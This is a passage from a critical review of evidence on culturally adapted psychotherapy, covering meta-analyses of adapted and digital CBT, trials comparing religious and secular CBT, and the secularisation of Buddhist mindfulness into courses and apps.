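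Publication bias could have raised the 0.52 estimate. Small trials vary a lot by chance, so a complete collection should include some with disappointing results. Hall and colleagues plotted their studies by size and effect and saw signs that such results were missing. They calculated that it would take 1,055 further studies with no effect to bring the overall average down to 0.10, which is reassuring about whether adapted treatments work at all. But nine unpublished trials of similar size in which adaptation made no difference would halve the 0.52.

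Later work has added little support. *Systemic Intervention Through Relational Savoring*, an article about a technique for strengthening family relationships, cites a review by Huey and colleagues in which only a few studies found adapted CBT better than standard CBT, and many of the others had nothing to compare adapted CBT with.

The trials could also understate the effect of adaptation, because nearly all of them used standard questionnaires. In Hall and colleagues' collection, only Hinton's group measured local complaints, such as neck-related panic in Cambodian patients and *nervios* (nerves) in Latino patients. The improvements were large, but the same therapist, who had unusual knowledge of the patients' languages and cultures, treated everyone in all four of the group's studies. Most of those studies also compared treatment with no treatment. Researchers could easily add measures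 of local complaints to a direct comparison.

### Two digital reviews with opposite conclusions

*Culturally adapted digital mental health interventions for ethnic/racial minorities* (Ellis, Draheim and Anderson, 2022) combined 12 randomised trials with 653 participants and found an average effect of 0.90. That is well above the 0.62 that Harrer and colleagues found for digital depression programmes in general, but it does not show that adaptation made the difference, because every comparison group was on a waiting list or in usual care rather than using an unadapted programme. The trials also averaged only about 54 people each, covered a range of problems and lost 42% of their participants on average. Most people did not finish the modules, although they reported high satisfaction.

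Balci, Spanhel and colleagues (2022) came to the opposite conclusion in *Culturally adapting internet- and mobile-based health promotion interventions*, where they suggest that adaptation may not repay the work it takes. The 13 trials they reviewed dealt with smoking, exercise, diet, drinking and sexual health, and in most of them the adapted programme did no better than the comparison.

But none of the comparison groups used the unadapted programme. They got nothing, a place on a waiting list, usual care or some other material. In one trial of 8,000 Chinese smokers, the comparison group got one text message a week. In two exercise trials, it got information on unrelated health topics. If an adapted exercise programme does no better than a website on unrelated topics, the original might have done equally badly or even worse. These trials therefore can't support the conclusion about wasted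 effort. Nine of the 13 programmes had only surface adaptations, so the trials also provide little evidence about the effects of years of interviews and redesign.

In their abstract, Balci and colleagues give pooled effects of 0.10 in the short term and 0.20 in the long term, both of which could be due to chance. But in the results section they write that the trials differed too much to pool, and they present them one by one. The averages combine outcomes as different as condom use, drinking and daily steps, so they are best ignored. The only pooled result that favours the adapted programmes is a long-term effect of 0.48 from three exercise trials with 296 people. It has the same limitation as the negative results, because the control groups in those trials did not get the original programme either.

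Balci and colleagues call their findings preliminary. Spanhel's earlier review of adapted internet programmes for mental health found no study that directly compared one with its unadapted version.

### How human help and weak comparisons inflate the results

A recent trial from Hong Kong shows how one programme can combine several advantages. Pan and Rafi (2025), in *Culturally Adapted Guided Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Hong Kong People*, randomly assigned 402 people with mild to moderate depressive symptoms to a website, an app or a waiting list. The eight modules were in Cantonese and used local case stories, with four-character Chinese idioms for habits of thought such as catastrophising. After 11 weeks, the two programme groups had done better than the waiting-list group by 1.07 and 1.15 on the trial's first depression scale, and by 0.78 and 0.95 on the PHQ-9.

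The participants also had an intake interview, then three one-hour sessions with a clinical psychologist, who gave feedback on their weekly assignments. That is much more help than Step-by-Step users in Lebanon got from lay helpers. The comparison group was waiting for treatment, so the trial is good evidence that the whole package works but doesn't show how much the idioms and case stories contributed. Pan and Rafi note a lack of direct comparisons between adapted and unadapted internet programmes.

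Harrer and colleagues report that the average effect of digital depression programmes was 0.21 lower against usual care than across all comparisons, and that guidance added 0.27 and 0.48 in the two direct tests. A guided programme tested against a waiting list could therefore look 0.5 to 0.7 better than an unguided one tested against usual care, even if both suited their users equally well. This gap is as large as the benefit Hall and colleagues attribute to adaptation.

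Adapted programmes may get more human help partly because the people who adapt them work closely with local clinics and communities. *Who gets included?*, a systematic review of digital and decentralised trials, reports that support from therapists or trained staff consistently helped keep participants engaged. Some reviewers might count this support as part of the adaptation, but a service would still need to know whether the benefit comes from the helper or the content, because it pays for them separately.

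### Do more adaptations mean larger effects?

If adaptation works, one might expect more of it to work better. The humanitarian article mentions an analysis of 65 studies in which treatments with the most adaptations did best. Harper Shehadeh, Heim and colleagues (2016), in *Cultural Adaptation of Minimally Guided Interventions for Common Mental Disorders*, reported the same pattern for self-help. They combined eight trials of books and online programmes for people with depression or anxiety, from cultures the programmes had not been designed for. One trial had two separate samples, so there were nine sets of results, with 684 people in total. The average effect was 0.81. (The abstract gives its range as 0.10 to 0.62, which does not contain the average. The first figure is presumably a misprint for 1.00.)

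They then scored each programme from 0 to 8 by how many of Bernal's elements its developers had addressed. Each additional element was associated with a 0.117 increase in effect size, which they describe as a 14% rise in efficacy.

| Participants and format | Elements adapted | Length in weeks | Helper contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese, book | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| Romanian, book | 0 | 4.5 | Yes |
| Chinese, urban, online | 3 | 4.5 | No |
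| Chinese, rural, online | 3 | 4.5 | No |
| Turkish migrants, online | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Japanese students abroad, book | 5 | 8 | No |
| Romanian, online | 5 | 9 | Yes |
| Pakistani, book | 5 | 12 | Yes |
| Chinese Australians, online | 7 | 8 | Yes |

Every programme with three or fewer elements lasted less than five weeks, and every programme with five or more elements lasted at least five weeks. Longer programmes might work better because they give people more time to practise, and these data can't separate that from any effect of the elements. Guidance is a less likely explanation, since both programmes that scored zero included some.

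The slope is also suspiciously steep. Extended to the ends of the scale, it implies an effect of roughly 0.4 for a programme with no adaptation and 1.3 for one with all eight elements. Nothing in the head-to-head trials suggests that adaptation can triple a programme's effect. In the insomnia trial with Black women, the tailored course reduced symptoms slightly less than the standard one.

Harper Shehadeh and colleagues acknowledge that other features of the trials might explain the pattern, and that they had only nine sets of results, when the recommended minimum for this kind of analysis is ten. In about half of the trials, the analysis included only people who had completed the trial. The scores are also generous, because an element counted even if the developers had considered a change and decided it was unnecessary. Spanhel and colleagues later scored internet programmes and found no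 clear link of this kind.

Harper Shehadeh and colleagues cite two earlier meta-analyses in which some kinds of change seemed to matter more than others. These were changes to goals, metaphors and symbols in one analysis, and to how the treatment explains the illness in the other. The results fit Heim and Kohrt's view that adapters should start with people's own concepts of distress. They are a reason to run the experiment Heim and Kohrt proposed, which would keep the exercises the same and vary the explanations. But the results come from comparisons between trials, so they could have the same causes as the pattern in the table.

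### Deep adaptation and dropout

The claim that deep adaptation reduces dropout has similar weaknesses. Only one programme in Tandon and colleagues' table, a mindfulness course for Chinese university students, had a dropout rate (9%) below the 11% they associate with deep adaptation. Its developers had consulted focus groups but followed no named framework.

Some of the low dropout figures in the paper's text don't match its table. The text gives 6.09% for an insomnia app in China, 8.4% for a programme for Spanish speakers with drug or alcohol problems and 10.5% for the insomnia course for Black women, but the table lists the same programmes at 11%, 12% and 22%. The 22% figure agrees with the trial's own report that 78% of women finished the course. The Chinese app is also a strange example, because the table lists China as both its country of origin and the country it was adapted for.

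The programme for American Indian and Alaska Native people had a 49% dropout rate, though it was about as thoroughly adapted as any on the list. Its developers drew on three frameworks and consulted people who had experienced addiction. The participants were outpatients with drug or alcohol problems, whose lives may have made it harder to finish a course than it was for the university students. Tandon and colleagues also count everyone who did not finish the programme as a dropout. Adherence was 74%, so many of those counted as dropouts must have done a good part of the course.

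Another programme, an online course for pregnant women in several countries, lost about 87% of its participants even though its developers had revised it based on users' comments. *A systematic review culturally adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy (CaCBT) for Arabic-speaking populations* reports dropout of 37% to 60%, with more people leaving online programmes than face-to-face therapy.

Tandon and colleagues could not pool their results because the trials defined and measured engagement too differently, so their contrast between deep and surface adaptation is an impression from reading the studies. Involving users in the design may still make people more likely to stay with a programme, but only head-to-head trials could test that.

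### Adapted CBT and the limits of an average

The most recent large analysis leaves out digital programmes. Wakif, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Outcomes of Culturally Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, combined 16 randomised trials of therapy with 4,787 participants. Adapted CBT reduced anxiety by 0.86, with a plausible range of 0.07 to 1.66. The effect on depression was 0.59, but this could have been chance, and it fell to 0.34 after a correction for missing small trials. Post-traumatic stress showed no reliable improvement. In their discussion, Wakif and colleagues nonetheless describe the effects on depression and anxiety as the strongest and most consistent.

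The trials' results varied widely, and about 96% of the variation in the anxiety and depression results reflected real differences between the trials rather than chance. For depression, the true effects had a standard deviation of 1.16 around the average. If that is right, the effect in a new setting could plausibly be anywhere from about three standard deviations better than the comparison group to nearly two worse. Effects that extreme are hard to believe, and errors in the published figures may explain some of them. A health service in Jordan, for example, could learn very little from this average about what to expect.

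Twelve of the 16 trials used usual care or a waiting list as the comparison, so the analysis can't isolate what adaptation adds. Wakif and colleagues also had to leave out 21 other eligible trials because the published statistics were incomplete and the researchers did not supply the missing numbers. Co-author Farooq Naeem, of the Southampton group, led one of the included trials.

Large effects outside the West are not clear evidence that adaptation works, though people sometimes read them that way. Hall and colleagues found an average effect of 0.76 for studies outside the United States and 0.63 for those inside it, a difference that could easily be chance. The studies abroad included some from England, Canada and Australia, so this did not compare Western with non-Western countries. About half of the studies abroad compared the treatment with nothing or a waiting list, against roughly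 40% of the American ones, which would tend to make the results abroad look better. Hall and colleagues analysed location and comparison group separately, so they did not test whether the gap would remain if trials were equally rigorous.

None of the studies abroad compared an adapted treatment with its unadapted version. The 0.52 is therefore an estimate for minority patients in American services, most of whom lived alongside the culture that produced the original treatment. For someone in Harare or Pristina, the original and adapted versions might differ much more, and adaptation might help more. Adaptation might also matter less there than having any treatment at all.

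## Trials of religious and secular versions of the same therapy

Comparing religious and secular versions of a therapy can test adaptation more cleanly than most of the pooled trials do, because researchers can write two CBT courses with the same techniques and put scripture and prayer in only one. The religious version, usually called religiously integrated CBT, uses the patient's own beliefs, practices and sacred texts where ordinary CBT uses secular arguments and activities.

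### What changes in a session

The fullest set of materials comes from the Center for Spirituality, Theology and Health at Duke University in North Carolina. Its *Therapy Manuals* page has versions for Christians, Jews, Muslims, Hindus and Buddhists, with separate workbooks for Sunni and Shia Muslims. In the Buddhist manual, the Center (2014) compares conventional CBT to a square inside a cube, meaning that therapists keep all of CBT and add religion to it.

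The thought record, a worksheet on which patients examine a painful thought, shows how this works. In *Religiously-Integrated Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, Pearce (2022) fills one in for a Christian who works from home and cannot get started. The religious version has one extra step. Pearce gives only the religious version, so the last entry in the conventional column below is invented.

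| Step | Conventional record | Religious record |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Wakes with dread, sits at the computer and does nothing | The same |
| Beliefs | "I'm incompetent and a fraud", and my late father would be ashamed | The same |
| Consequences | Shame 9 out of 10, sadness 8, anxiety 8; gives up and watches television | The same |
| Dispute | I am labelling myself. My boss has never given me poor feedback, and I solve many customers' problems | The same |
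| Religious resources | No such step | Romans 8:1 (no condemnation for those in Christ) and James 1:5 (God gives wisdom to those who ask) |
| New belief | I do my job reasonably well. If I get a new skill wrong, I can try again | God knows my limitations and is not ashamed of me. If I get it wrong, I am already accepted and can try again |

The two columns reach nearly the same conclusion for different reasons. The conventional answer depends on the person's record at work, so a bad review would weaken it. A bad review would not undermine the religious answer, but a loss of faith would.

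Some therapists have replaced the secular argument with a religious one instead of adding to it. De Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida (2021), in *Religion-Adapted Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, describe a Christian protocol that answers the belief "I must be thoroughly competent" with a verse from Isaiah comparing all our righteous acts to filthy rags. The verse comforts someone who believes that everyone falls short and God forgives them anyway, but to anyone else it could seem to confirm the low opinion of themselves that comes with depression.

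The other techniques change in similar ways. *Conventional Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression In Clients with Chronic Physical Illness* (Propst, Robins and colleagues, 2014) asks patients to meditate on their breathing for 20 minutes a day and to arrange regular coffee or phone calls with a friend. In the religious version, patients meditate on a passage of scripture and look for someone in their congregation to spend time with and pray for. They list things they are grateful for and thank God for them in prayer. Forgiveness also becomes a goal, and patients may need to forgive themselves, other people or God. Pearce would have them acknowledge the hurt first.

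The secular version isn't entirely secular. Its list of 41 pleasant activities includes going to church, and its breathing exercises come from mindfulness, which has Buddhist roots.

### The Duke trial

Koenig, Pearce and colleagues (2015), in *Religious vs. conventional cognitive behavioral therapy for major depression*, randomly assigned 132 people with major depression and a chronic illness to either the religious or the conventional therapy. Each patient had ten 50-minute sessions over 12 weeks, and 94% of the sessions were by telephone. All the patients were at least somewhat religious or spiritual.

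After 12 weeks the two groups differed by only a third of a point on a 63-point depression scale. The margin of error was about 3.5 points either way, so a modest advantage for either version remains possible. Pearce's slides describe religious CBT as "as effective as" conventional CBT, but a trial of this size can reliably detect only differences of about 0.5 standard deviations or more. The researchers had designed the religious treatment themselves, with a grant from the John Templeton Foundation, which supports research on religion. Any resulting bias would probably have favoured the religious version.

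The more religious the patients were, the better they did with the religious version relative to the conventional one. This pattern only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.048), and the researchers call the advantage slight. The more religious patients also kept up with the religious therapy better (85.7% against 65.9%), though that difference could be due to chance. De Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida write in a table that religious CBT "was better" for more religious clients, which overstates the evidence.

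The trial also provides much more evidence about Christians than about anyone else. By Pearce's figures, 87% of the religious group were Christian and 7.7% were Buddhist. The percentages for Jews, Muslims and Hindus correspond to one person each. The Duke team had written a Hindu manual, a Jewish manual and two sets of Muslim materials, but the trial provided almost no evidence about whether any of them worked.

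### Other trials and the pooled results

Six of the ten trials that de Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida reviewed included a secular version of the same kind of therapy. The Duke trial was the largest of the six, and one of the others had only ten participants. In an early trial of mental imagery, fewer people remained depressed after religious imagery than after non-religious imagery. The other five trials found no clear advantage for the religious version in treating depression. In one of them, from 1992, only religious CBT beat the waiting list on the main depression questionnaire, but it did not reliably beat standard CBT.

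The same trial found that religious CBT worked better when non-religious therapists delivered it. This result is surprising, but with 66 patients spread over four groups, it may well have been due to chance.

*Integrating clients' religion and spirituality within psychotherapy* (2018), a meta-analysis by Laura Captari and colleagues, combined 97 studies with 7,181 participants. It analysed symptoms and spiritual wellbeing separately and grouped the studies by what the religious therapy was compared with.

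| Comparison | Psychological outcomes | Spiritual outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Other, non-religious therapies | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| The same therapy without the religious content | 0.13 (could be chance) | 0.34 |

The benefit for symptoms shrinks as the comparison gets stricter, as it does in trials of cultural adaptation generally. Only the last row isolates the religious content. Captari and colleagues conclude that the two versions are equally effective against distress, but their p-value of 0.258 implies a plausible range for the difference of about −0.10 to 0.36, which includes the 0.34 benefit found for spiritual wellbeing. The analysis gives good evidence that religious content improves spiritual wellbeing, but leaves open whether it also relieves distress a little.

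A later meta-analysis, *The evaluation of religious and spirituality-based therapy compared to standard treatment* (Bouwhuis-van Keulen, Koelen and colleagues, 2023), pooled 23 randomised trials and found a larger advantage, 0.52 over regular treatments, or 0.44 for symptoms alone. But "regular treatments" include more than the same therapy without the religious content, so the 0.44 should be compared with Captari's 0.33 and does not replace the 0.13.

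### What happened to spiritual wellbeing in the Duke trial

Koenig, Pearce and colleagues (2016) studied the same 132 patients in *Effects on Daily Spiritual Experiences of Religious Versus Conventional Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. Spiritual experiences became more frequent in both groups, and somewhat more so with the religious version, but the difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.18). Koenig also found no significant difference in purpose in life between the two versions in *Effects of Religious vs. Conventional Cognitive-Behavioral Therapy on Purpose in Life*.

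Patients' spirituality scores rose even with secular therapy, perhaps because the questionnaire includes questions about inner peace and thankfulness as well as closeness to God. People recovering from depression probably feel more peaceful and thankful. Patients whose spirituality scores rose most also tended to become less depressed, but either change could have caused the other.

The religious version's advantage on spiritual outcomes came closest to statistical significance among the less religious patients (p = 0.07), while its advantage on depression appeared among the more religious. Perhaps devout patients already had a rich spiritual life and instead gained a therapy they could believe in. Both patterns are weak enough that a larger trial might find neither.

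### Behavioural activation for Muslims

The most favourable recent result comes from therapy for Muslims with depression. *Treating depression in Muslim communities* (Mir, West and colleagues, 2026) combined three trials with 266 patients in Britain, Pakistan and Turkey. Therapists began by asking patients what they valued in life. Patients who named religion could use a booklet that draws on Islamic teachings to support hope and activity. Patients given the adapted therapy ended 2.72 points lower on the 27-point PHQ-9 depression scale, or nearly 0.4 standard deviations, and attended 30% more sessions.

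The comparison group got CBT in Pakistan and Turkey, and either CBT or social support from a voluntary organisation in Britain. It did not get behavioural activation without the Islamic material, so the benefit could come from the religious content, from behavioural activation, or from both.

The outcome measure also favours the therapy that people stayed in, because each patient's final score came from the last session they attended. In Britain, 51.7% of the comparison group came only once, against 13.6% of the adapted group. Patients who left after one session had no time to improve, with or without treatment, before their final score. Following up everyone at the same date would have removed this problem.

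The better attendance is still impressive. In interviews, patients said the therapy respected who they were, and therapists said it helped them challenge beliefs such as the idea that depression is a punishment from God. Mir and colleagues report results for depression, anxiety, activity and quality of life but not for spiritual wellbeing, so we cannot tell whether the therapy also improved that, as Captari's analysis would lead us to expect.

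### Online courses, prayer apps and chatbots

Religious CBT also exists as an internet course. Tulbure, Andersson and colleagues (2018), in *Religious versus Conventional Internet-based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression*, randomly assigned 79 people to a religious course, a conventional one or a waiting list. They found no difference between the two courses, but with about 26 people per group, they could reliably have detected only a difference of nearly 0.8 standard deviations or more.

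Religious participants found the religious course more appealing at the start, and the researchers infer that such a course makes treatment more accessible. That is plausible, but everyone in the trial had already volunteered for an online course.

Many more believers use products that are not courses of therapy. Hallow offers guided prayer, mainly to Catholics, while chatbots such as QuranGPT and GitaGPT answer questions by drawing on the Qur'an or the Bhagavad Gita. The trial by Tulbure and colleagues is not evidence that these products work, because a chatbot that supplies a verse doesn't take users through planned activities or a thought record. Download figures can show that people want religious help on their phones, but not whether it improves their mental health. Wirosa, Pandanwangi and Sarjana undertook their review, *Digital Religious Engagement in Relation to Anxiety and Depression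 in Adults*, because the role of online religious activity in mental health was still unclear.

Chatbots can also appear to claim religious authority. In 2024 the American group Catholic Answers introduced a chatbot priest called Father Justin, but dropped the priestly character within days after users objected that it acted as if it could give the sacraments.

### Which outcome should decide?

Suppose the last row of Captari's table is right, and the religious version relieves depression no better than the secular one but does more for spiritual wellbeing. A health service with a budget for treating depression would judge the two equally effective and choose whichever was cheaper or easier to staff. A devout patient who thinks recovery includes being able to pray again would judge the religious version better, while agreeing with the health service about every number in the trial. The same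 disagreement would arise over Rupa, the invented vegetable seller, if one researcher counted her symptoms and her neighbours watched for her return to the shared work.

A therapy that has people pray and read scripture will raise their scores on a questionnaire about religious experience, so the spiritual result of 0.34 is not good evidence that the therapy treats depression better. The gain still counts if the patient wanted it.

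An average effect can't easily show whether the religious or secular version is better, because patients may value the same outcome differently. For a patient who feels better after leaving a strict congregation, a rise in religious feeling might be a harm, though a spiritual wellbeing questionnaire would record it as a benefit. Reporting symptoms and spiritual wellbeing separately, as Captari and colleagues do, lets patients and services decide how much weight to give each, whereas a combined score would hide the weighting.

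### Objections from believers and doubters

Some believers may feel that religious CBT reduces faith to a technique. People who pray because they believe they owe it to God may dislike rating their mood afterwards. The Duke authors explain CBT to Christians by pointing out that *metanoia*, the Greek word the Bible translates as "repent", literally means to change one's mind. But repentance in Christianity is also about sin, which the CBT version leaves out. Defenders can reply that believers have long turned to prayer for comfort, and that a therapist can help a depressed woman pray again without thinking comfort is the only purpose of prayer. This reply seems right if the patient was already religious, but it would be harder to defend teaching prayer as a mood exercise to someone who was not.

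A second worry is that therapists will act as clergy. Seven of the ten protocols that de Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida reviewed explicitly told therapists to respect clients' beliefs and not to proselytise, and Pearce recommends consulting clergy or referring patients to them. But some protocols ask therapists to change beliefs about God, such as the belief that he is punishing the patient. Pearce responds that the therapist looks for conflicts between a belief and the patient's own religious values. This works well if the patient's tradition clearly teaches that God forgives. In a tradition that teaches that God sometimes punishes, the therapist would be taking sides in a religious argument.

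Pressure on doubters is probably the most practical problem. Pearce's teaching cases include Hee Jung, a Christian who prayed for her unborn baby every morning and evening for five months and then miscarried. She is furious with God for breaking a promise, and avoids her friends at church because she thinks her anger is unchristian. A verse about God's care, which helped the man in the thought record, could make her feel worse. Pearce would start by exploring her anger without trying to solve it, which a good therapist could do but an unguided app that sends everyone a daily verse could not.

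Non-religious people may also end up in religious therapy without asking for it. In a trial of religious therapy for anxiety that included religious and non-religious patients, only the religious patients improved faster. *So Much Comes Up*, an article on a Dutch therapy group about meaning and religion, reports that patients rarely refused to join because of their outlook on life, though some found the topics too challenging. Patients in a clinic can find it awkward to turn down part of their treatment, so the low number of refusals is not strong evidence of consent.

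People who share a religion do not share all its beliefs. *Cultural perspective on religion, spirituality and mental health* describes religious CBT as trying to bring a person's beliefs into line with religious teaching. De Abreu Costa and Moreira-Almeida say nearly the opposite, that it uses the client's own beliefs. Both descriptions can be accurate, because a therapist can let the patient choose the religious passage, while a workbook has to use the same one for everybody. Separate Sunni and Shia workbooks help only a little, since two Sunni Muslims may disagree about whether depression is a test, an illness or a sign of weak faith.

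In the British trial of behavioural activation, two patients dropped out because their therapists had assumed what their religious values were instead of asking, as the protocol required.

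## Mindfulness apps and what was left out of Buddhist practice

Religious CBT adds scripture and prayer to a secular treatment, whereas mindfulness programmes took most of the religion out of a religious practice. In these programmes, mindfulness usually means paying attention to the present moment, deliberately and without judgement. For Buddhists in Asia it was one part of a path to liberation from suffering. An American hospital turned it into a course, companies turned it into apps, and researchers are now adapting the result for students in Pakistan and Indonesia.

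### From Burmese retreats to an American hospital

For most of Buddhist history, few laypeople meditated. Most gave food to monks, kept moral precepts and hoped for a better rebirth. This began to change in Burma after 1885, when Britain conquered the last independent part of the country and removed the king who had supported the monasteries. The monk Ledi Sayadaw feared that Buddhism would decline under foreign rule, so he taught laypeople Buddhist philosophy and told them they could practise insight meditation without becoming monks. In the mid-twentieth century, the monk Mahasi Sayadaw taught insight meditation to large numbers of laypeople in intensive retreats. Some young Americans who had studied in these lineages opened a retreat centre, the Insight Meditation Society, in Barre, Massachusetts, in 1976.

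Jon Kabat-Zinn, a molecular biologist at the University of Massachusetts Medical School, went on a two-week retreat in the spring of 1979. Kabat-Zinn (2011), in *Some Reflections on the Origins of MBSR*, recalls having a ten-second "vision" there of meditation spreading through hospitals to people who would never visit a Zen centre. He started a programme at his own hospital that September, later called mindfulness-based stress reduction (MBSR). It is an eight-week course of group classes and daily home practice.

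Kabat-Zinn deliberately left Buddhist language out of his course. He "bent over backward" to stop people seeing it as Buddhist, "New Age" or "flakey", because he thought that would keep it out of mainstream medicine. He avoided the word *dharma*, which means both the Buddha's teachings and the way things are. He used the word "stress" because almost everyone relates to it, and noted that some scholars use it to translate *dukkha*, the Buddhist term for suffering. The Vietnamese Zen master Thich Nhat Hanh sent an endorsement for Kabat-Zinn's first book that used "dharma" four times. Kabat-Zinn worried that the endorsement might do more harm than good, but printed it as the preface.

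Kabat-Zinn did not think he had removed the substance of Buddhist practice from his mindfulness course. He used "mindfulness" to stand for the whole dharma, and said the course was only as good as its teacher's understanding. In a later paper, he wrote that the course should not explicitly teach patients the Buddhist foundations it grew out of. The ethics would have to reach patients mostly through the teacher's behaviour, and an app with recorded instructions has no such teacher.

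### From the hospital to the phone

A 1993 television documentary showed ordinary patients meditating at the clinic, and Kabat-Zinn's second book became a bestseller the next year, according to Lion's Roar's *Jon Kabat-Zinn*. Andy Puddicombe, an English former Buddhist monk, co-founded Headspace in 2010, and two British entrepreneurs started Calm in 2012. Both apps offer short recorded meditations and have since added much other content, such as Calm's bedtime stories for adults.

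Furnell, Van Gordon and Elander (2024), in *A Comparison of the Effects of Ethics- Versus Wisdom-Based Mindfulness Practices*, explain that traditional Buddhist training has three parts. Concentration steadies the mind. Ethics includes compassion and five precepts against killing, stealing, lust, lying and intoxicants. Wisdom is insight into how things are, including no-self, the doctrine that a person has no permanent, separate self. Secular programmes kept mainly the concentration part of this training.

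| | Buddhist training | Kabat-Zinn's course | Headspace and Calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics | Precepts and compassion | Implicit, through the teacher | Some kindness exercises, no precepts |
| Community | Monks, teachers and fellow Buddhists | Weekly class | Usually none, as the user practises alone |
| No-self | A central insight | Not taught as doctrine | At most, advice not to identify with one's thoughts |
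| Goal | Liberation from suffering | Living better with stress, pain and illness | Less stress, better focus and sleep |

This was a deep adaptation because it changed the goal and the rationale, even though someone following the breath on an app is doing much the same thing as a beginner on a retreat. The Burmese reformers had already changed who meditated and how they learned, but they kept the precepts and the aim of liberation.

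### The quarrel over "McMindfulness"

The management professor Ronald Purser and the Zen teacher David Loy popularised "McMindfulness" as a term of abuse. In *Beyond McMindfulness* (2013), they argue that the quality of mindfulness in Buddhism depends on how a person thinks, speaks, acts and earns a living, so it is not an ethically neutral technique. On this view, Buddhists would not say that a trader who meditates to stay calm while cheating clients is practising right mindfulness, even in a reduced form. Purser and Loy do grant that millions of people get real benefits, such as less stress and better concentration.

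They object mainly to what companies do with the technique. Tricycle, a Buddhist magazine, reported that they found it "understandable" to separate mindfulness from its religious setting but objected to the rush to sell it. Purser (2019) expanded this criticism of the mindfulness industry into a book, *McMindfulness*. An employer that overloads its staff can give them an app without reducing their workload, and staff who still feel stressed may conclude that they are not meditating properly. This part of the argument could be tested by checking whether firms that offer apps do less about workload, but the experiments described below don't address it.

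In *Mindful America* (2014), the historian of religion Jeff Wilson describes how promoters detached mindfulness from monks and ritual, making doctors, psychologists and entrepreneurs the authorities on it, and then marketed it to middle-class Americans. But he also argues that Buddhism has usually won over new societies by offering practical benefits. If so, selling meditation as a cure for stress resembles the way earlier Buddhists offered rites for health or protection.

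Kabat-Zinn defends himself by saying he meant to put the dharma in a new context, not take it out of context, so that people who could not hear it in its traditional forms could use it. Tricycle's review of his second book praised him for bringing meditation to plumbers, prison inmates and laundry workers, but noted that some Buddhists had criticised him. Buddhist teachers are on both sides. Thich Nhat Hanh endorsed the course, while Purser is an ordained teacher in a Korean Zen order, according to his publisher, Repeater Books.

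Some people might object that the course contains too much Buddhism. When an interviewer for Tricycle asked whether colleagues at the medical centre knew he was teaching the dharma, Kabat-Zinn answered yes, "but only if they understand what dharma is". He added that the clinic was not "a closet religious organization". A Christian or Muslim patient might still want to know that the teacher regards the course as a way of conveying the Buddha's teachings. Avoiding Buddhist words made the course acceptable in a hospital but made it harder for patients to tell what they were agreeing to. The apps have less of this problem because they contain less Buddhism.

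### Stress relief, for those who continue

Short exercises can calm people, which nobody in this dispute denies. *Self-administered mindfulness interventions reduce stress in a large, randomized controlled multi-site study* (Sparacio, IJzerman and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which researchers at 37 sites randomly assigned 2,239 people to one of four 15-minute recorded exercises or to a story excerpt. The exercises were attending to each part of the body in turn, following the breath, walking slowly, and wishing oneself and others well. All four exercise groups reported less stress than the story group, with effect sizes between 0.45 and 0.56.

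Participants answered the questions straight after listening, so the trial shows that a recording can calm people briefly, but not that it makes their lives less stressful. About 94% were students, all were fluent in English, and the researchers excluded anyone with a history of mental illness. People who heard part of a spy novel by John le Carré were more tense than those who heard Tolkien, and when the researchers left out the le Carré listeners, the walking exercise was no longer clearly better than the stories.

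Wishing people well contains some of the kindness that critics find missing elsewhere, but in this trial it relieved stress about as much as following the breath. The result gives an app company interested only in relieving stress no reason to prefer either exercise.

*Improvements in Stress, Affect, and Irritability* (2018) reports a trial of Headspace that compared meditating with learning about meditation. The comparison group used the same app to listen to excerpts from Puddicombe's audiobook on meditation. Both groups heard his voice for the same length of time, so any advantage for the meditators should come from the practice and not from his manner or ideas.

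The defence that a secular form reaches more people depends on how many of them continue. *An Online Mindfulness Intervention for International Students* (Balci, Küchler and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which adherence to online mindfulness programmes ranged from 35% to 92%. *Feasibility and Acceptability of an Online Mindfulness-Based Intervention for Stress Reduction* (Sarfraz, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2023) mentions a self-paced website for Chinese students that lost 74.7% of its participants. These people had joined a study, and researchers sent them reminders. People who download an app on their own have less reason to continue, so the number of downloads greatly overstates how many people an app teaches to meditate.

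### Does leaving out the ethics make people less kind?

Critics worry that mindfulness without ethics encourages self-absorption. Chen and Jordan (2018) tested this in *Incorporating Ethics Into Brief Mindfulness Practice*, using recordings much like an app's. They randomly assigned students to secular mindfulness, mindfulness with ethical teaching, or poetry analysis, for ten minutes a day over six days. The ethical version added the Buddhist ideas of doing no harm and of the interdependence of all beings. One recording reminded listeners that everyone breathes the same air. Afterwards, the students read about a homeless widow and her son, and could donate part of their $15 payment to a charity that was trying to house them.

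Both kinds of mindfulness reduced stress by about a quarter of a standard deviation compared with analysing poems, so the ethical teaching did not weaken that benefit. The ethical group gave about $1.50 more on average than the secular group. But neither group's giving differed reliably from that of the students who had analysed poems, and the overall difference in giving among the three groups narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.067).

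Among students who had scored low on empathy beforehand, those who practised secular mindfulness donated less than those who analysed poems. This result worried Chen and Jordan, though it was only just significant (p = 0.047). Among students high in empathy, ethical mindfulness raised donations. Chen and Jordan suggest that mindfulness makes people act more on the values they already have. That is plausible, but the ethical recordings may simply have reminded students to be generous, without any help from the meditation. A fourth group that heard the ethical teaching but did not meditate would have separated the two explanations. The analysis also left out 305 of the original 926 students, mostly because they skipped exercises or never answered the final questions.

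Poulin, Ministero and colleagues (2021), in *Minding Your Own Business?*, tested whether the effect of mindfulness on helping others depends on how people see themselves. People with an independent self-view think first of personal traits ("I am smart"), while people with an interdependent one think first of relationships and groups ("I am a daughter"). In the first study, 366 students at the University at Buffalo spent 15 minutes either following their breath or letting their minds wander, and both groups believed they were meditating. They then read about a charity for poor and homeless people and could stuff envelopes for its appeal. Mindfulness lowered the number of envelopes stuffed by 15% among students with a more independent self-view and raised it by 17% among those with a more interdependent one.

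In the second study, the researchers tried to change students' self-view. Students read a story about a trip to the city, written with either "I" or "we", and clicked on every pronoun. They then meditated or let their minds wander. Mindfulness raised the odds of volunteering by 40% in the "we" group and lowered them in the "I" group. The article reports a 33% decrease, but its odds ratio of 0.77 means a 23% decrease.

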